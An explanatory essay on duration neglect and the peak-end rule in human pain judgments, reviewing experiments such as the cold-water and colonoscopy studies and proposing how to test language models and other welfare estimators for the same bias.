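# Duration neglect and peak-end effects in machine welfare judgments

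## How welfare is added up over time, and what a welfare estimator is

Duration neglect is the tendency to judge a past experience with little regard for how long it lasted. Psychologists documented it in the early 1990s in people who had watched unpleasant films or gone through painful medical examinations. Their later judgments tracked the worst and last moments of the episode, a pattern called the peak-end rule, and hardly tracked its length.

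Computer systems now make the same kind of judgment. Researchers have trained models to score how pleasant an event would be, and they ask general-purpose language models to rate experiences in words. A welfare estimator is any system that takes a description or record of an experience and returns a number, ranking or choice for how good or bad it was for the one who had it. Whether such systems share the human habit matters most when their outputs are added together, because the sum will be badly wrong if ten minutes of pain and ten hours of the same pain get nearly the same score.

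### From Bentham's list to the area under a curve

The view that duration should count is much older than the psychology. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, listed what makes a pleasure or pain greater or smaller. For a single sensation in one person, he named intensity, duration, certainty and propinquity (nearness in time). To judge an act, he added fecundity (the chance that more sensations of the same kind follow) and purity (the chance that none of the opposite kind do). He also included extent, the number of people affected.

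Bentham then told the reader to subtract each person's total pain from their total pleasure and add up the results for everyone. Choosing the act with the best overall total is a hedonic calculation. He expected people only to keep this method in mind, not to carry it out before every decision.

Bentham's chapter has no rule for combining intensity with duration. The economist Francis Edgeworth sketched one in 1881, in a passage that *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) quotes at length. Edgeworth imagined a perfect instrument that continually records the intensity of a person's pleasure as a curve on a moving surface. The quantity of happiness between two times is the area between the curve and the zero line.

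The height of the curve is moment utility, how good or bad the experience is at one instant. (Kahneman and colleagues call it instant utility.) The area is total utility. With u(t) for moment utility at time t, an episode that lasts from 0 to T has total utility

U = ∫ u(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = T.

When intensity is constant, total welfare is intensity times duration. If an episode has several stretches of constant intensity, the total is the sum of each stretch's intensity times its duration.

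The zero line marks the state that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Without it, nobody could say whether an extra minute adds to the total or subtracts from it. Kahneman and colleagues think people can find this point reliably, much as they can tell when water feels neither hot nor cold.

Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, argue for adding up suffering over time rather than averaging it. Their example is a patient who has a painful injection every day. Anyone who agrees that the difference between suffering nine injections and suffering seven is the pain of the eighth and ninth has accepted an additive measure of suffering, and the same reasoning applies to continuous pain. Kahneman and colleagues give a formal version of the argument, which derives the integral from a few axioms that a critic may still dispute.

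### Three definitions and one example

A retrospective evaluation is a single judgment of a whole episode, made after it ends or after someone has read its full record. For painful episodes it is easier to use higher numbers for worse experiences, so let p(t) be the pain at time t and J the judged badness of the whole episode.

Temporal monotonicity is the requirement that more pain makes an episode worse and more pleasure makes it better. If E is an episode and x a further stretch joined to its end, then

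J(E + x) > J(E) whenever p(t) > 0 throughout x,

and the inequality turns round when x is pleasant throughout. Total utility always meets this requirement, because a painful stretch can only add to the area on the painful side of the line. Fredrickson and Kahneman give the requirement the force of a logical principle.

The peak-end rule replaces the area with two readings from the curve, the most intense moment and the final one:

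J = (peak pain + final pain) / 2.

The formula does not include duration, so a judge who uses it gives an hour of steady pain at 6 the same score as a minute at 6.

Duration neglect is the broader notion. Fredrickson and Kahneman define it as "little or no independent effect of duration" on retrospective evaluations. The word "independent" matters, because pain often builds up as an episode goes on. A long episode may then earn a worse score through its higher peak, with its length contributing nothing of its own. To isolate the effect of length, hold the pain constant and vary only T. If judged badness then grows as

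J ∝ T^k,

the power k is the duration exponent. At k = 1, doubling the length doubles the judged badness, as total utility requires. At k = 0.5, doubling the length raises it by only 41 percent, and at k = 0 the length makes no difference whatever.

Two invented episodes show how much the results of these rules can differ. Episode A is 60 seconds of pain at 8 out of 10. Episode B is the same 60 seconds followed by 30 seconds of pain at 5.

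| | Episode A | Episode B |
|---|---|---|
| Total (pain × seconds) | 480 | 630 |
| Average over all moments | 8 | 7 |
| Peak-end score | 8 | 6.5 |

B contains everything in A plus another 150 units of pain, so it is clearly worse by the total. But it looks better by the peak-end rule, because its milder ending lowers its pain score. The pair is modelled on the cold-water experiment that Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) report in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*.

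Someone who prefers B has violated temporal monotonicity, but the preference alone does not show which rule they used. A plain average over all 90 seconds also favours B, without giving the peak or the ending special weight. The preference also does not prove that the judge ignored length. If a judge multiplies the peak-end score by T^k, B is rated milder for any k below about 0.51, so a judge can give length considerable weight and still get this pair wrong. Ariely, Kahneman and Loewenstein (2000), in *Joint Comment on "When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?"*, accept that choosing an option that contains all the pain of its rival and more does not, by itself, demonstrate duration neglect.

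### Three kinds of welfare estimator

The simplest welfare estimator is a formula into which a person enters how intense each pleasure or pain would be, how long it would last and how likely it is. CogSci Summaries, a site that condenses research papers, gives one such formula as the sum, over everyone affected, of intensity times duration times probability. The early machine-ethics program Jeremy is of this kind. Because the programmer set the exponent on duration to 1, any neglect of duration must come from the numbers the user enters.

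A trained estimator is one whose judgments researchers fit to human ratings or preferences. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) describe an early one in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. They had workers write pairs of short scenarios and rank them by how pleasant each would be for the person in it. Other workers ranked the scenarios again, and the team dropped pairs that drew substantial disagreement, which left about 23,000. In one pair, a person learns of a cancer diagnosis on a birthday or on a wedding day, and the workers ranked the wedding day as worse. The team then tuned language models to output one number per scenario, higher for the more pleasant of the two. Mazeika, Tang and colleagues (2022) applied the same idea to video in *How Would The Viewer Feel?*, using pleasantness rankings of 26,670 clips. Workers in both projects compared different events or different clips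 rather than long and short versions of one experience.

A prompted estimator is a general language model asked in words for a welfare judgment. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) had ten models rate, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy), how it would feel to win or lose small sums of money. They varied the amount of money and left duration out. In *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026), a model reads what a fan wrote about a day at the ballpark and predicts the fan's rating of the whole experience, from 0 to 10. The experience can also be the model's own, if it has any. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) discusses work by Ren and colleagues in which models compare two conversations presented to them as experiences.

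A formula estimator's code multiplies by time, but a trained or prompted estimator need not do so. Training rewards only agreement with the human rankings. If the people who made the rankings overlooked duration, a model that also overlooks it will match them better than one that correctly integrates pain over time. If they took duration into account, the model can learn to do so too, provided the examples vary enough in duration.

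A user usually can't just multiply a trained estimator's score by the length of the episode, because the score has no fixed zero. Hendrycks and colleagues chose comparisons over numerical ratings partly because utilities of this sort are defined only up to a change of scale and starting point. Suppose a model scores one pain at −2 and a milder one at −1. Ten minutes of the sharper pain comes to −20 and thirty minutes of the milder one to −30, so the long mild episode is worse. If we add 3 to every score, each pairwise ranking stays the same and the model fits its training data exactly as well as before. But the products become +10 and +60, so the long mild episode is now better. Before multiplying, someone has to establish which score corresponds to a neutral experience, which can't be done from rankings alone.

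Prompted estimators raise a different doubt, because they may rate an episode without multiplying intensity by time. The model receives the episode's length as a few words among many, such as "for half an hour" or "all night". Such models also learned from text that is, as Marks and Vollberg put it, "saturated with human reports of feelings", and they may have picked up duration neglect and peak-end effects from those reports. However, a current language model can easily multiply 8 by 60, and may well do so if it works through its answer in writing. Experiments are needed to show whether it does this when prompted only to say how bad the episode was.

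### Total badness and badness per moment

"How bad was it?" can be a question about an episode's total badness or about how bad it was per moment. Only the total should grow with length. An hour of a steady headache contains six times as much pain as ten minutes of it, but is equally bad per moment. In the example above, B is worse than A in total but milder per moment (7 against 8), so a person who calls B the milder episode may not be mistaken.

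In everyday speech, people tend to use the per-moment reading. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Daniel Kahneman agree that describing the worst moment properly answers the question "how painful was your colonoscopy?", even without saying how long the examination took. They also agree that an instruction to rate "total pain" is hard to write and hard to follow. They disagree about how much this explains. Ariely and Loewenstein regard it as a serious problem for studies that rely on ratings. In their own experiments, reported in *When does duration matter in judgment and decision making?* (2000), people paid more attention to duration when the form of the response depended less on conversational habit. Kahneman replies that people also neglected duration when they ranked films in order to keep the overall unpleasantness of a videotape as low as possible, a task for which length plainly matters.

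Leaving length out of one's memory of an episode also has a practical benefit. Ariely and Loewenstein point out that people often know how long the next episode will last, or can decide when to stop it. They can apply a remembered quality directly to the new length, but if they remember only a total, they first have to divide out the old length. On this view, a duration-free judgment is useful, but treating it as a total is a mistake.

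The instructions behind the machine estimators are ambiguous in the same way. A worker who ranks scenarios from most to least pleasant, or a fan who rates a day out of 10, could reasonably be judging either how pleasant the experience is per moment or how pleasant it is in total. An estimator that gives a ten-minute headache and an hour-long one the same score may therefore be reproducing correct per-moment judgments. Equal scores show duration neglect only if the prompt or the rating task asks for the total.

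To get around this difficulty with human respondents, Kahneman and colleagues suggest asking separately how long the episode lasted and how bad it was on average, then combining the answers. For episode B, the answers would be 90 seconds and 7, and 90 × 7 gives the total of 630.

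## Experiments on how people judge painful episodes

Asking for length and average pain separately is only necessary if people don't already combine the two when they look back. Psychologists have tested whether they do, using cold water, films, heat, noise and a vice closed on a finger, and also in hospital during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. Most of the people judging had been through the episode themselves, but others had only read about it or watched it happen to someone else. The second group's judgments are a closer guide to those of a language model, which has only a description to go on.

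### Episodes people lived through

In the cold-water study, Kahneman and colleagues had 32 male students hold a hand in painfully cold water twice. One trial lasted 60 seconds at 14 °C. The other, with the other hand, began with the same 60 seconds and continued for 30 more while a hidden pump warmed the water by about one degree. The students reported their discomfort throughout on a meter running from 0 to 14. Their ratings averaged about 8.4 after a minute in both trials and fell by an average of 2.65 during the extra half-minute, so it still hurt.

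The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat. Twenty-two of the 32 chose the longer one, as did 24 of 37 in a repetition of the experiment without the meter. Of the original 32, 17 said afterwards that the long trial had lasted longer, nine noticed no difference and six thought the short trial had lasted longer. One student, on comparing the two lengths, muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense." The students' beliefs about the lengths correlated only weakly with their choices (0.16).

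Someone who gives length some weight could still make this choice, so the better evidence of duration neglect comes from 11 students who felt little or no relief as the water warmed. For them, the long trial meant much the same pain for 50 percent longer, so anyone who took length into account should have avoided it. Six of the 11 did, which is about what chance would produce, but the sample is too small to settle anything.

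Fredrickson and Kahneman varied length more widely. They showed 32 students 12 plotless film clips, from penguins diving off a glacier to an amputation. Each student saw half of the clips in a short version and the other half in a version about three times as long. The students moved a slider to show how they felt from second to second. After each clip they marked a 100 mm line to show how much pleasure or displeasure they had experienced overall.

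The unpleasant clips averaged 29 seconds in the short version and 84 seconds in the long one. Mean displeasure rose from 55 to 65. If the left end of the line ("no displeasure at all") counts as a true zero, those figures imply a duration exponent of about 0.16. Length itself may not explain even this small effect, because the slider readings grew worse as the clips went on. When Fredrickson and Kahneman controlled for the worst and final readings, the correlation between length and overall displeasure fell from 0.25 to −0.02. They advise caution about that figure, which is based on only six clips per student.

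The exponent may also understate how much length affected the ratings, because the scale stopped at 100. A student who marked a short clip at 55 could not mark one three times as bad at 165. But this limit cannot explain why two of the pleasant clips scored lower in their longer versions. Waves breaking on a beach scored 51 at 29 seconds and 45 at 100 seconds, even though the average slider reading stayed on the pleasant side throughout. Under temporal monotonicity, the extra 71 seconds should have raised the score.

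The clips gave weaker support for the special role of endings. For the unpleasant clips, adding the final reading barely improved a prediction that already included the worst reading. The two readings were so closely correlated (0.91) that it was hardly possible to separate their effects.

Colonoscopies let researchers study painful episodes that lasted minutes rather than seconds. Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996), in *Patients' Memories of Painful Medical Treatments*, asked patients to report their pain every 60 seconds during the procedure and to judge its total pain afterwards. An early account of the data covers 101 patients, whose procedures lasted 4 to 69 minutes. Patients' judgments of total pain rose with their worst report and with their reports from the last three minutes. They did not remember the long procedures as particularly bad.

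About a month later the researchers asked 89 of the patients whether they would choose a colonoscopy or a stomach X-ray in future. The choice had a correlation of 0.01 with the length of the procedure, which Kahneman reported only later, in the joint comment by Ariely and colleagues. Ariely and Loewenstein are unpersuaded, because only 17 percent of the patients had gone without drugs and sedatives can distort the sense of time. They add that the choice was hypothetical and that the worst and last moments predicted it poorly too, explaining less than 4 percent of it. Kahneman replies that patients who had to report their pain every minute could hardly lose track of time, and that the few who had no anaesthetic showed no effect of length either.

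A correlation cannot show that the ending caused the memory, so Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) ran a randomised trial with 682 patients, reported in *Memories of colonoscopy*. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which is uncomfortable but much less painful than the earlier part of the procedure. Pain over the last three minutes averaged 1.7 out of 10 in this group and 2.5 in the other. This group rated "the total discomfort from the procedure" at 4.4 out of 10, compared with 4.9 in the other group.

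The effect on behaviour was less certain. Over a median follow-up of 5.3 years, 53 percent of the patients with the gentler ending returned for another colonoscopy, compared with 48 percent of the rest. This was the trial's main analysis, and chance could easily explain the difference. After the researchers adjusted for earlier colonoscopies, the reason for the examination and abnormal findings, the odds of returning were 41 percent higher with the gentler ending (confidence interval 2 to 96 percent).

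In the trial, the procedure with the gentler ending lasted 27.6 minutes on average, against 26.8 without it, and average pain was slightly lower. Multiplying average duration by average pain gives about 97 pain-minutes with the gentler ending and 99 without it, so the averages do not support the frequent description of the trial as a case of patients preferring more pain. The trial shows that a milder ending improves the memory of an episode, but the comparison between its two groups shows almost nothing about the effect of length.

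The trial's evidence on length comes from differences among patients. Average pain and length were almost uncorrelated, and each varied by about the same proportion around its mean. If patients had reported average pain times length, and the two were independent, their ratings would have had a correlation of about 0.66 with each, though noise in the ratings would lower this. The actual correlations were 0.56 with average pain and 0.10 with length. Redelmeier and colleagues also found correlations of 0.44 with the worst moment and 0.33 with the final minutes, so average pain predicted memory better than either component of the peak-end rule.

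### Episodes people read about

Everyone in these studies judged the episodes from memory, and many of the hospital patients had taken drugs that impair memory. If people neglected duration only because they forgot it, there would be little reason to expect the same from a language model with the whole record in its prompt.

Carol Varey and Kahneman removed the need for memory in *Experiences Extended Across Time* (1992). In their second experiment, subjects judged how bad each episode had been overall from a row of numbers, which they took to be another person's discomfort ratings from 0 to 10. The person had supposedly given a rating every five minutes during something unpleasant, such as standing in an awkward position or listening to a loud drill. Subjects were told that the discomfort stopped as soon as the episode ended, so they didn't have to guess at any lingering pain. The episodes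 lasted 15 to 35 minutes and differed in how bad the discomfort was and whether it was rising or falling.

Subjects could have found the total discomfort by adding up the numbers on the page. Few can have done so, because their judgments depended heavily on whether discomfort was rising or falling and very little on length. In a reanalysis of the published data reported by Fredrickson and Kahneman, the worst and last ratings together accounted for 94 percent of the variance in the judgments. Adding length accounted for a further 3 percent.

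One pair of episodes shows the pattern. The first lasted 15 minutes and had the ratings 2, 5, 8. The second was the same but with five more minutes of moderate discomfort, rated 4. Subjects judged the second episode less bad. If each rating stands for its five minutes, the totals are 75 for the first and 95 for the second, which is 27 percent more discomfort.

The longer episode also has a slightly lower average discomfort, 4.75 against 5. The peak-end rule gives a much wider gap, 6 against 8. Kahneman and colleagues write that subjects judged the longer series "much less aversive", which fits the peak-end rule better than a plain average. The colonoscopy patients' memories, by contrast, tracked the average most closely. Perhaps the last number in a short row is easier to notice than the last minutes of a medical procedure.

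The share of variance that duration explains depends on how much the episodes varied in duration and in everything else. These episodes differed widely in intensity, but the longest was only 2.3 times as long as the shortest, so the 3 percent figure should not be read as a duration exponent. The worst and last ratings left 6 percent of the variance unexplained, and duration accounted for half of that. Subjects gave duration a small weight, but consistently enough for its effect to be statistically significant.

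In *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, Ed Diener, Derrick Wirtz and Shigehiro Oishi (2001) tested the same idea on whole lives instead of episodes lasting minutes. Their subjects read a short biography of a fictional woman who died suddenly and painlessly. In some versions she was extremely happy all her life and died at either 30 or 60. Doubling the length of her life made no difference to how desirable subjects found it. Adding five years that were pleasant but less happy made the life seem worse, while adding five years of milder misery to a miserable life made it seem better.

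Diener and colleagues also asked how much total happiness the woman had experienced, and the answers showed the same neglect of duration. A reader could fairly judge how desirable a life was without counting years, but thirty more years of great happiness must add to a total, so this result is hard to explain as a misunderstanding of the question.

People who watch someone else's pain judge it much the same way. In the 1996 colonoscopy study, the doctor and nurse each estimated the patient's overall discomfort without seeing the minute-by-minute reports. Their estimates depended on the worst and final moments and were unrelated to the procedure's length. The staff had taken no sedatives, so Kahneman counts their judgments as evidence that the drugs did not cause the patients' duration neglect. Ariely and Loewenstein reply that staff who knew how the drugs affected patients' sense of time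 would have allowed for that effect in their estimates.

Fredrickson and Kahneman also had a second group, of 96 students, rank the film clips by the effect they would have on most people. Half of these students knew about the ranking task before they watched, and half learned of it only afterwards. For the unpleasant clips, the correlation between length and rank was 0.24 among students who knew beforehand and 0.12 among the rest, so even those who knew gave length little weight. The difference between the two groups falls just short of the usual standard of significance, but it suggests that memory makes duration neglect worse.

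Ariely and Loewenstein object that these students may have ignored length on purpose, thinking that the researchers would decide later how much of each clip to show. Kahneman calls this a strained reading. The instructions referred to the clips the students had just seen, and nobody had told the students that other versions existed.

When asked for a general opinion about pain, people treat duration as important. In *Combining Experiences Over Time* (1998), Dan Ariely, who spent a long time as a burn patient, reports asking 18 staff members at a burn centre how best to remove a dressing. Eighty-nine percent believed that patients remember less pain overall when the pain is more intense but shorter, and thought it worth raising the peak to reduce the length. Fredrickson and Kahneman also note that people commonly measure the severity of a jail sentence or a hospital stay by its length. The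 same people may believe that duration matters and still ignore it when they evaluate a particular episode.

### When duration does count

Ariely tested the staff's belief with two experiments. In the first, 20 volunteers felt heat on the forearm for 10 or 14 seconds and then rated the overall pain from 0 to 100. When the temperature stayed constant, the extra four seconds made no difference to the ratings at three of the four temperatures. At the lowest, it did, because some people felt pain only in the longer trial. When the temperature rose or fell during the trial, people rated the longer trials as slightly worse.

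Because a four-second difference is small, the second experiment used durations of 10, 20 and 40 seconds. Forty people put a finger in a vice, which Ariely tightened to levels just above each person's pain threshold. Duration now affected the ratings whether the pressure was steady or changing. Ariely rescaled each person's ratings to a standard deviation of 10, because people used the scale differently. Increasing the duration from 10 to 40 seconds raised the rescaled ratings by 2.4 points when the pressure was steady and by 5.5 when it changed.

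These results are evidence against complete duration neglect, but judged pain rose far less than proportionally with duration. Given the spread of the original ratings, 5.5 converted points equal no more than about 13 points on the 100-point scale, where the average rating was 53. A fourfold increase in length therefore raised judged pain by at most about a quarter, a duration exponent below 0.2. The film clips gave nearly the same figure.

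The vice experiment also tested whether reporting pain as it happens changes the later judgment. Each person did one set of trials with a running rating and one without. The length of the pain affected the later judgment less in the set with running ratings. Ariely explains this by saying that people who had just produced a series of numbers judged the whole by drawing on the average of those numbers, which does not grow with time.

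Charles Schreiber and Kahneman (2000) also found effects of length in *Determinants of the Remembered Utility of Aversive Sounds*. They played people unpleasant noises of several lengths and loudnesses, and people rated the longer noises worse. But the effects of length and loudness were additive, so extra seconds worsened the rating by about the same amount whether the noise was loud or soft. If people had been rating the total unpleasantness, each extra second of a louder noise would have counted for more. A judge can therefore respond to length in every trial without multiplying intensity by duration.

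Ariely and Loewenstein attribute part of duration neglect to conversational habit. In four experiments, they independently varied the influence of this habit and whether people had a standard of comparison for their answer. People gave more weight to length when their response relied less on conversational habit or a standard of comparison. In one experiment, people considered how much payment they would accept for enduring the pain, and length had a robust effect even though they encountered the episodes one at a time.

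Kahneman objects to the design of the four experiments, in all of which the same people were given episodes of many different lengths. Any quantity that keeps changing attracts attention, and people may conclude that the experimenter expects them to respond to it. He compares duration with other quantities that people overlook, such as the number of animals killed in an ecological disaster. In the joint comment he argues that people neglect such quantities completely only when each person sees a single value, and that the quantity always has some effect when the same person judges several values in a fully crossed design.

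Ariely and Loewenstein reply that length did not stand out in their experiments, because they also varied the starting level, slope and final level of the episodes. They also cite earlier experiments of the same general design that found much weaker effects of length than theirs did. By the end, the dispute is mostly about which design resembles ordinary life. Kahneman thinks people normally evaluate events one at a time and later choose by those evaluations. Ariely and Loewenstein point to the many decisions in which people trade time against other things, such as which route to take home or when to go to the supermarket. All three agree that people use duration when something draws their attention to it, as happens with commuting or labour pain.

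Balca Alaybek and colleagues pooled 174 effect sizes from this literature in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (2022). The peak-end score correlated at about 0.58 with people's overall evaluations, while the effect of duration was close to zero. The peak-end score predicted evaluations better than the first moment, the least intense moment or the trend, but only about as well as the average of all moments, which matches the colonoscopy trial. The evidence that people neglect duration is therefore stronger than the evidence that they use the peak-end rule. For adding up welfare, the choice between the peak-end score and the average often doesn't matter, because neither counts duration.

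The evidence for the peak-end rule is also weaker for pleasure than for pain. In studies with 988 children and adults, Eric Mah and Daniel Bernstein (2019) did not find the rule in simple positive experiences. Their null results do not undermine the findings on pain, but they are a reason not to assume that pleasant episodes follow the same rule.

### What a machine that imitates people should do

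If a welfare estimator reproduced human evaluations perfectly and was given single descriptions of steady pain that differed only in length, it would rate the longer ones slightly worse. The film-clip and vice experiments suggest a duration exponent between 0.1 and 0.2, so a tenfold increase in length would raise judged badness by 26 to 58 percent. These figures come from episodes that lasted between 10 seconds and two minutes, so they are not a reliable guide to an illness of several months. The biography experiments suggest that neglect may be just as strong over decades.

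The same estimator would prefer the discomfort series 2, 5, 8, 4 to the series 2, 5, 8. It would probably make this mistake even with access to the full record, since human readers did. A longer context window or better memory would not help, because the error comes from how the estimator combines the numbers.

The estimator's answers will probably also change with the form of the request. Length will probably matter more when one prompt contains several episodes of different lengths, or when the question is how much money would compensate someone for the pain. A user who tests the estimator only with side-by-side comparisons could conclude that it handles duration well, then apply it to thousands of cases one at a time, where it does so badly. Asking for a rating of each stage before the overall rating may not help, because in Ariely's experiment that procedure pulled people's judgments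 towards the average and made length count for less.

A language model has learned both from what people say about pain in general and from how they rate particular episodes, and these conflict on how much length matters. A model that follows the burn-centre staff will give length so much weight that it rates a sharper, shorter pain as the better option, while one that follows the subjects who read rows of discomfort ratings will give length almost no weight. We can't tell from the human experiments which pattern a given model will follow when someone asks it for a number.

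## How to test a machine for duration neglect

The simplest way to find out how a model treats duration is to hold the pain at one level, vary only how long it lasts, and ask the model to judge the whole episode. No published study seems to have done this with a language model or with a reward model, which developers train on human preferences to score a chatbot's replies. The test below therefore adapts designs that psychologists used on people.

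A test of duration neglect needs to hold the intensity of an experience fixed and vary its length. Two existing designs come close. In *Cash or Comfort?* (2025), Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues asked six language models whether to accept money on a user's behalf for waiting, or going hungry, for a stated number of minutes. The length varies, but the model accepts or refuses an offer, and the design doesn't fix how unpleasant each minute is. Their one pain scenario, an electric shock, varies only in strength. The other design is a game by Keeling and colleagues, which *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) describes and extends. The model can score the most points only by accepting pain at a stated intensity from 1 to 10, but the pain always lasts "a brief interval".

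### Four episodes that separate the rules

The test uses episodes A and B from the earlier example and adds two more. C is A at twice the length. D has the same two stretches as B in the opposite order, so the milder pain comes first. Four hypothetical judges rate the episodes. A totaller, an averager and a peak-end judge apply the three rules from the earlier example, and a last-moment judge considers only the ending.

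| | A: 60 s at 8 | B: 60 s at 8, then 30 s at 5 | C: 120 s at 8 | D: 30 s at 5, then 60 s at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totaller | 480 | 630 | 960 | 630 |
| Averager | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Peak-end judge | 8 | 6.5 | 8 | 8 |
| Last-moment judge | 8 | 5 | 8 | 8 |

From these scores we can work out which episode in each pair a judge would call worse.

| Pair | Totaller | Averager | Peak-end judge | Last-moment judge |
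|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | B | A | A | A |
| A and C | C | equal | equal | equal |
| A and D | D | A | equal | equal |
| B and D | equal | equal | D | D |
| C and D | C | C | equal | equal |
| B and C | C | C | C | C |

Comparing A with C is the simplest test of length, because they differ in nothing else, and only the totaller finds C worse. Comparing A with D reveals more about which rule a judge uses, because the totaller finds D worse, the averager finds A worse and the other two judges see no difference. B and D contain the same pain in a different order, so a judge who finds one worse is responding to the order. Every judge should find C worse than B. An estimator that gets this pair wrong has probably misread the descriptions, and its other answers are of little use.

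The peak-end and last-moment judges agree on every pair because the worst pain is 8 in all four episodes. A fifth episode, 60 seconds at 6 followed by 30 seconds at 5, distinguishes them. The last-moment judge scores it the same as B, while the peak-end judge scores B as worse (6.5 against 5.5).

Many estimators will probably fall between these rules, giving length some weight but not full weight. If an averager multiplies its score by T^k, it rates A worse than D until k passes about 0.33, then rates D worse. The film and vice experiments suggest an exponent of 0.1 to 0.2 for people, and the averager would still rate A worse in that range.

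### Running the test

1. Describe one source of pain in neutral words, give its level on a scale from 0 to 10, and say that the level stays constant. Vary the length by doubling it several times, and repeat the series at two or three levels of pain.
2. Put each episode in a fresh prompt and ask how bad it was in total. Repeat each prompt many times, because a model's answers can differ between runs.
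3. Run the series again with the model's earlier ratings in view, and once more with all the episodes in a single prompt. Marks and Vollberg used these three conditions for sums of money.
4. Present A, B, C and D in pairs, in both orders, and allow the answer "equally bad".
5. In separate prompts, ask how long each episode lasted and how bad it was on average.
6. Do all of this both with an instruction to give only the answer and with room for written reasoning.

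If a trained estimator accepts only a description, the tester can't instruct it to judge the total, but can still give it the descriptions and compare the scores.

### Three measures

If judged badness follows J = cT^k, then taking logarithms of both sides gives

log J = log c + k log T.

This is a straight line, and its slope is the duration exponent. The scores below are invented to show the calculation.

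| Length (minutes) | Invented score | Score if proportional to length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 23 | 40 |
| 4 | 26 | 80 |
| 8 | 30 | 160 |

In base-2 logarithms the lengths become 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the invented scores become 4.32, 4.52, 4.70 and 4.91. The best-fitting line rises by 0.19 per step, so k is about 0.19. Each doubling of the length raises the score by about 14 percent, whereas it would double a totaller's score.

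The slope means this only if a score of 0 stands for no pain at all. An estimator that starts from 20 and adds exactly 10 points a minute gives scores of 30, 40, 60 and 100 for episodes of 1, 2, 4 and 8 minutes. The fitted exponent is 0.58, although every minute adds the same amount. Testers can correct for the starting point by including painless episodes of each length and subtracting their scores from those of the painful episodes before taking logarithms. This step is essential for a trained estimator, which has no fixed zero.

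Marks and Vollberg fit the power curve directly to the ratings, which avoids taking the logarithm of zero. They also fit a straight line, and keep the power curve only if it fits enough better to justify its extra parameters. For some models they add a curve that rises steadily and then flattens. A test of duration should include that curve, because an estimator whose ratings rise steadily with duration until they reach the top of the scale can otherwise appear to have a low exponent.

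The second measure is the rate of monotonicity violations, the share of comparisons in which an estimator rates an episode as milder when it has an extra painful stretch. This measure doesn't require a scale with a zero point, so it suits trained estimators. If an estimator ignores length, its ratings of A and C differ only by chance, which can push its violation rate on that pair towards one half. A rate well above one half on A and B shows that the milder ending lowers the estimator's rating of how bad the episode is. Low rates are weaker evidence, because an estimator that gives length even a slight positive weight can rank A and C correctly every time.

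Regression can handle episodes that differ in several ways at once. The tester fits

J = a + b₁(peak) + b₂(end) + b₃(mean) + b₄(length)

to a large set of episodes and compares the weights. A, B, C and D are too few for this, and their identical peaks make b₁ impossible to estimate. The formula also describes a totaller badly, because total pain is the mean multiplied by the length. The tester can add the total as a further term, or take logarithms of the score, the mean and the length, in which case a totaller has a weight of exactly 1 on both the mean and the length.

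The test needs episodes that a peak-end judge would rate differently from a judge who averages every moment. Most of Varey and Kahneman's discomfort series rise or fall in even steps. When a series falls evenly, as in 8, 5, 2, the average of the peak and the end is also the average of the whole series. The tester therefore can't use half of their main set to tell the two kinds of judge apart. With a language model, the tester can easily write hundreds of series in which the worst moment comes early, late or in the middle.

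Liersch and McKenzie (2009), in *Duration neglect by numbers*, gave 37 students Varey and Kahneman's task with some longer series added, and fitted a separate regression to each student's judgments. The plain average best explained the judgments of 59 percent of the students, the peak-end score those of 19 percent, and the sum those of 5 percent. This difference did not show in the students' mean ratings, which correlated almost equally with the plain average (0.87) and the peak-end score (0.84). When Liersch and McKenzie excluded the students whose judgments the peak-end score explained best, the correlation rose to 0.95 for the plain average and fell to 0.63 for the peak-end score.

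The case for the peak-end rule in Varey and Kahneman's data is weaker because it rested on group averages. A tester who pools the scores of ten models could make the same mistake, so each model needs its own regression.

Liersch and McKenzie also suggest a pair of series that distinguishes averaging from the peak-end rule. Adding a rating of 6 to the series 2, 5, 8 raises the average from 5 to 5.25 but lowers the peak-end score from 8 to 7. A judge who averages the ratings will therefore find the longer series worse, while one who follows the peak-end rule will find it milder.

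### Other explanations for a low exponent

If a model gives A and C nearly the same score, it may have neglected duration, but several features of the test could also produce that result.

A model may appear to neglect duration only because the rating scale has an upper limit. If it scores one minute of pain at 60 out of 100, it can't score two minutes at 120. Liersch and McKenzie guarded against this by matching the scale to the task. Their longest episodes had ten ratings of at most 10 each, so the largest possible sum was 100, the top of the response scale. A tester can also remove the upper limit by calling A "100" and asking for any number that expresses how bad C is by comparison. But then every prompt about C also mentions A, so the test no longer measures separate evaluation. It is best to run both versions. Marks and Vollberg list unbounded scales among the extensions still to be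 tried.

*Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) reports that models' scores for the same texts also shift when the scale's range, sign or number format changes. In three open models tested at three levels of reasoning effort, more reasoning reduced the shifts only slightly. But in one of them, Qwen3.8 27B, changing the range moved 19.1 percent of texts into a different category at the lowest level and 22.0 percent at the highest.

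A model may also repeat a number from the prompt. If it answers "8" to every episode with pain at 8, its answers will look like perfect duration neglect. Marks and Vollberg flag answers that echo the stated amount of money. In a duration test, the tester can make echoes easy to spot by asking for the overall score on a different scale from the pain level.

Ratings also need checking against choices. In *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, models' choices between gambles conflicted with the prices they gave those gambles 48.4 percent of the time at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7 percent at the highest. A model might likewise rate A and C equally but choose A when asked which one to spare someone from.

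The wording of the question is harder to control. Liersch and McKenzie asked "how bad the overall experience is", in instructions taken from Varey and Kahneman. Some of the 59 percent who averaged may have taken this to mean how bad it was per moment. A tester can ask for the average and the total in separate prompts. If a model gives A and C the same average but C twice the total, it can distinguish the two. However, a prompt that defines the total as intensity multiplied by time turns the test into arithmetic. It is more useful to compare answers to that prompt with answers to an ordinary question such as "How much suffering did this cause altogether?" A model that succeeds only with the definition can calculate a total but doesn't do so by default.

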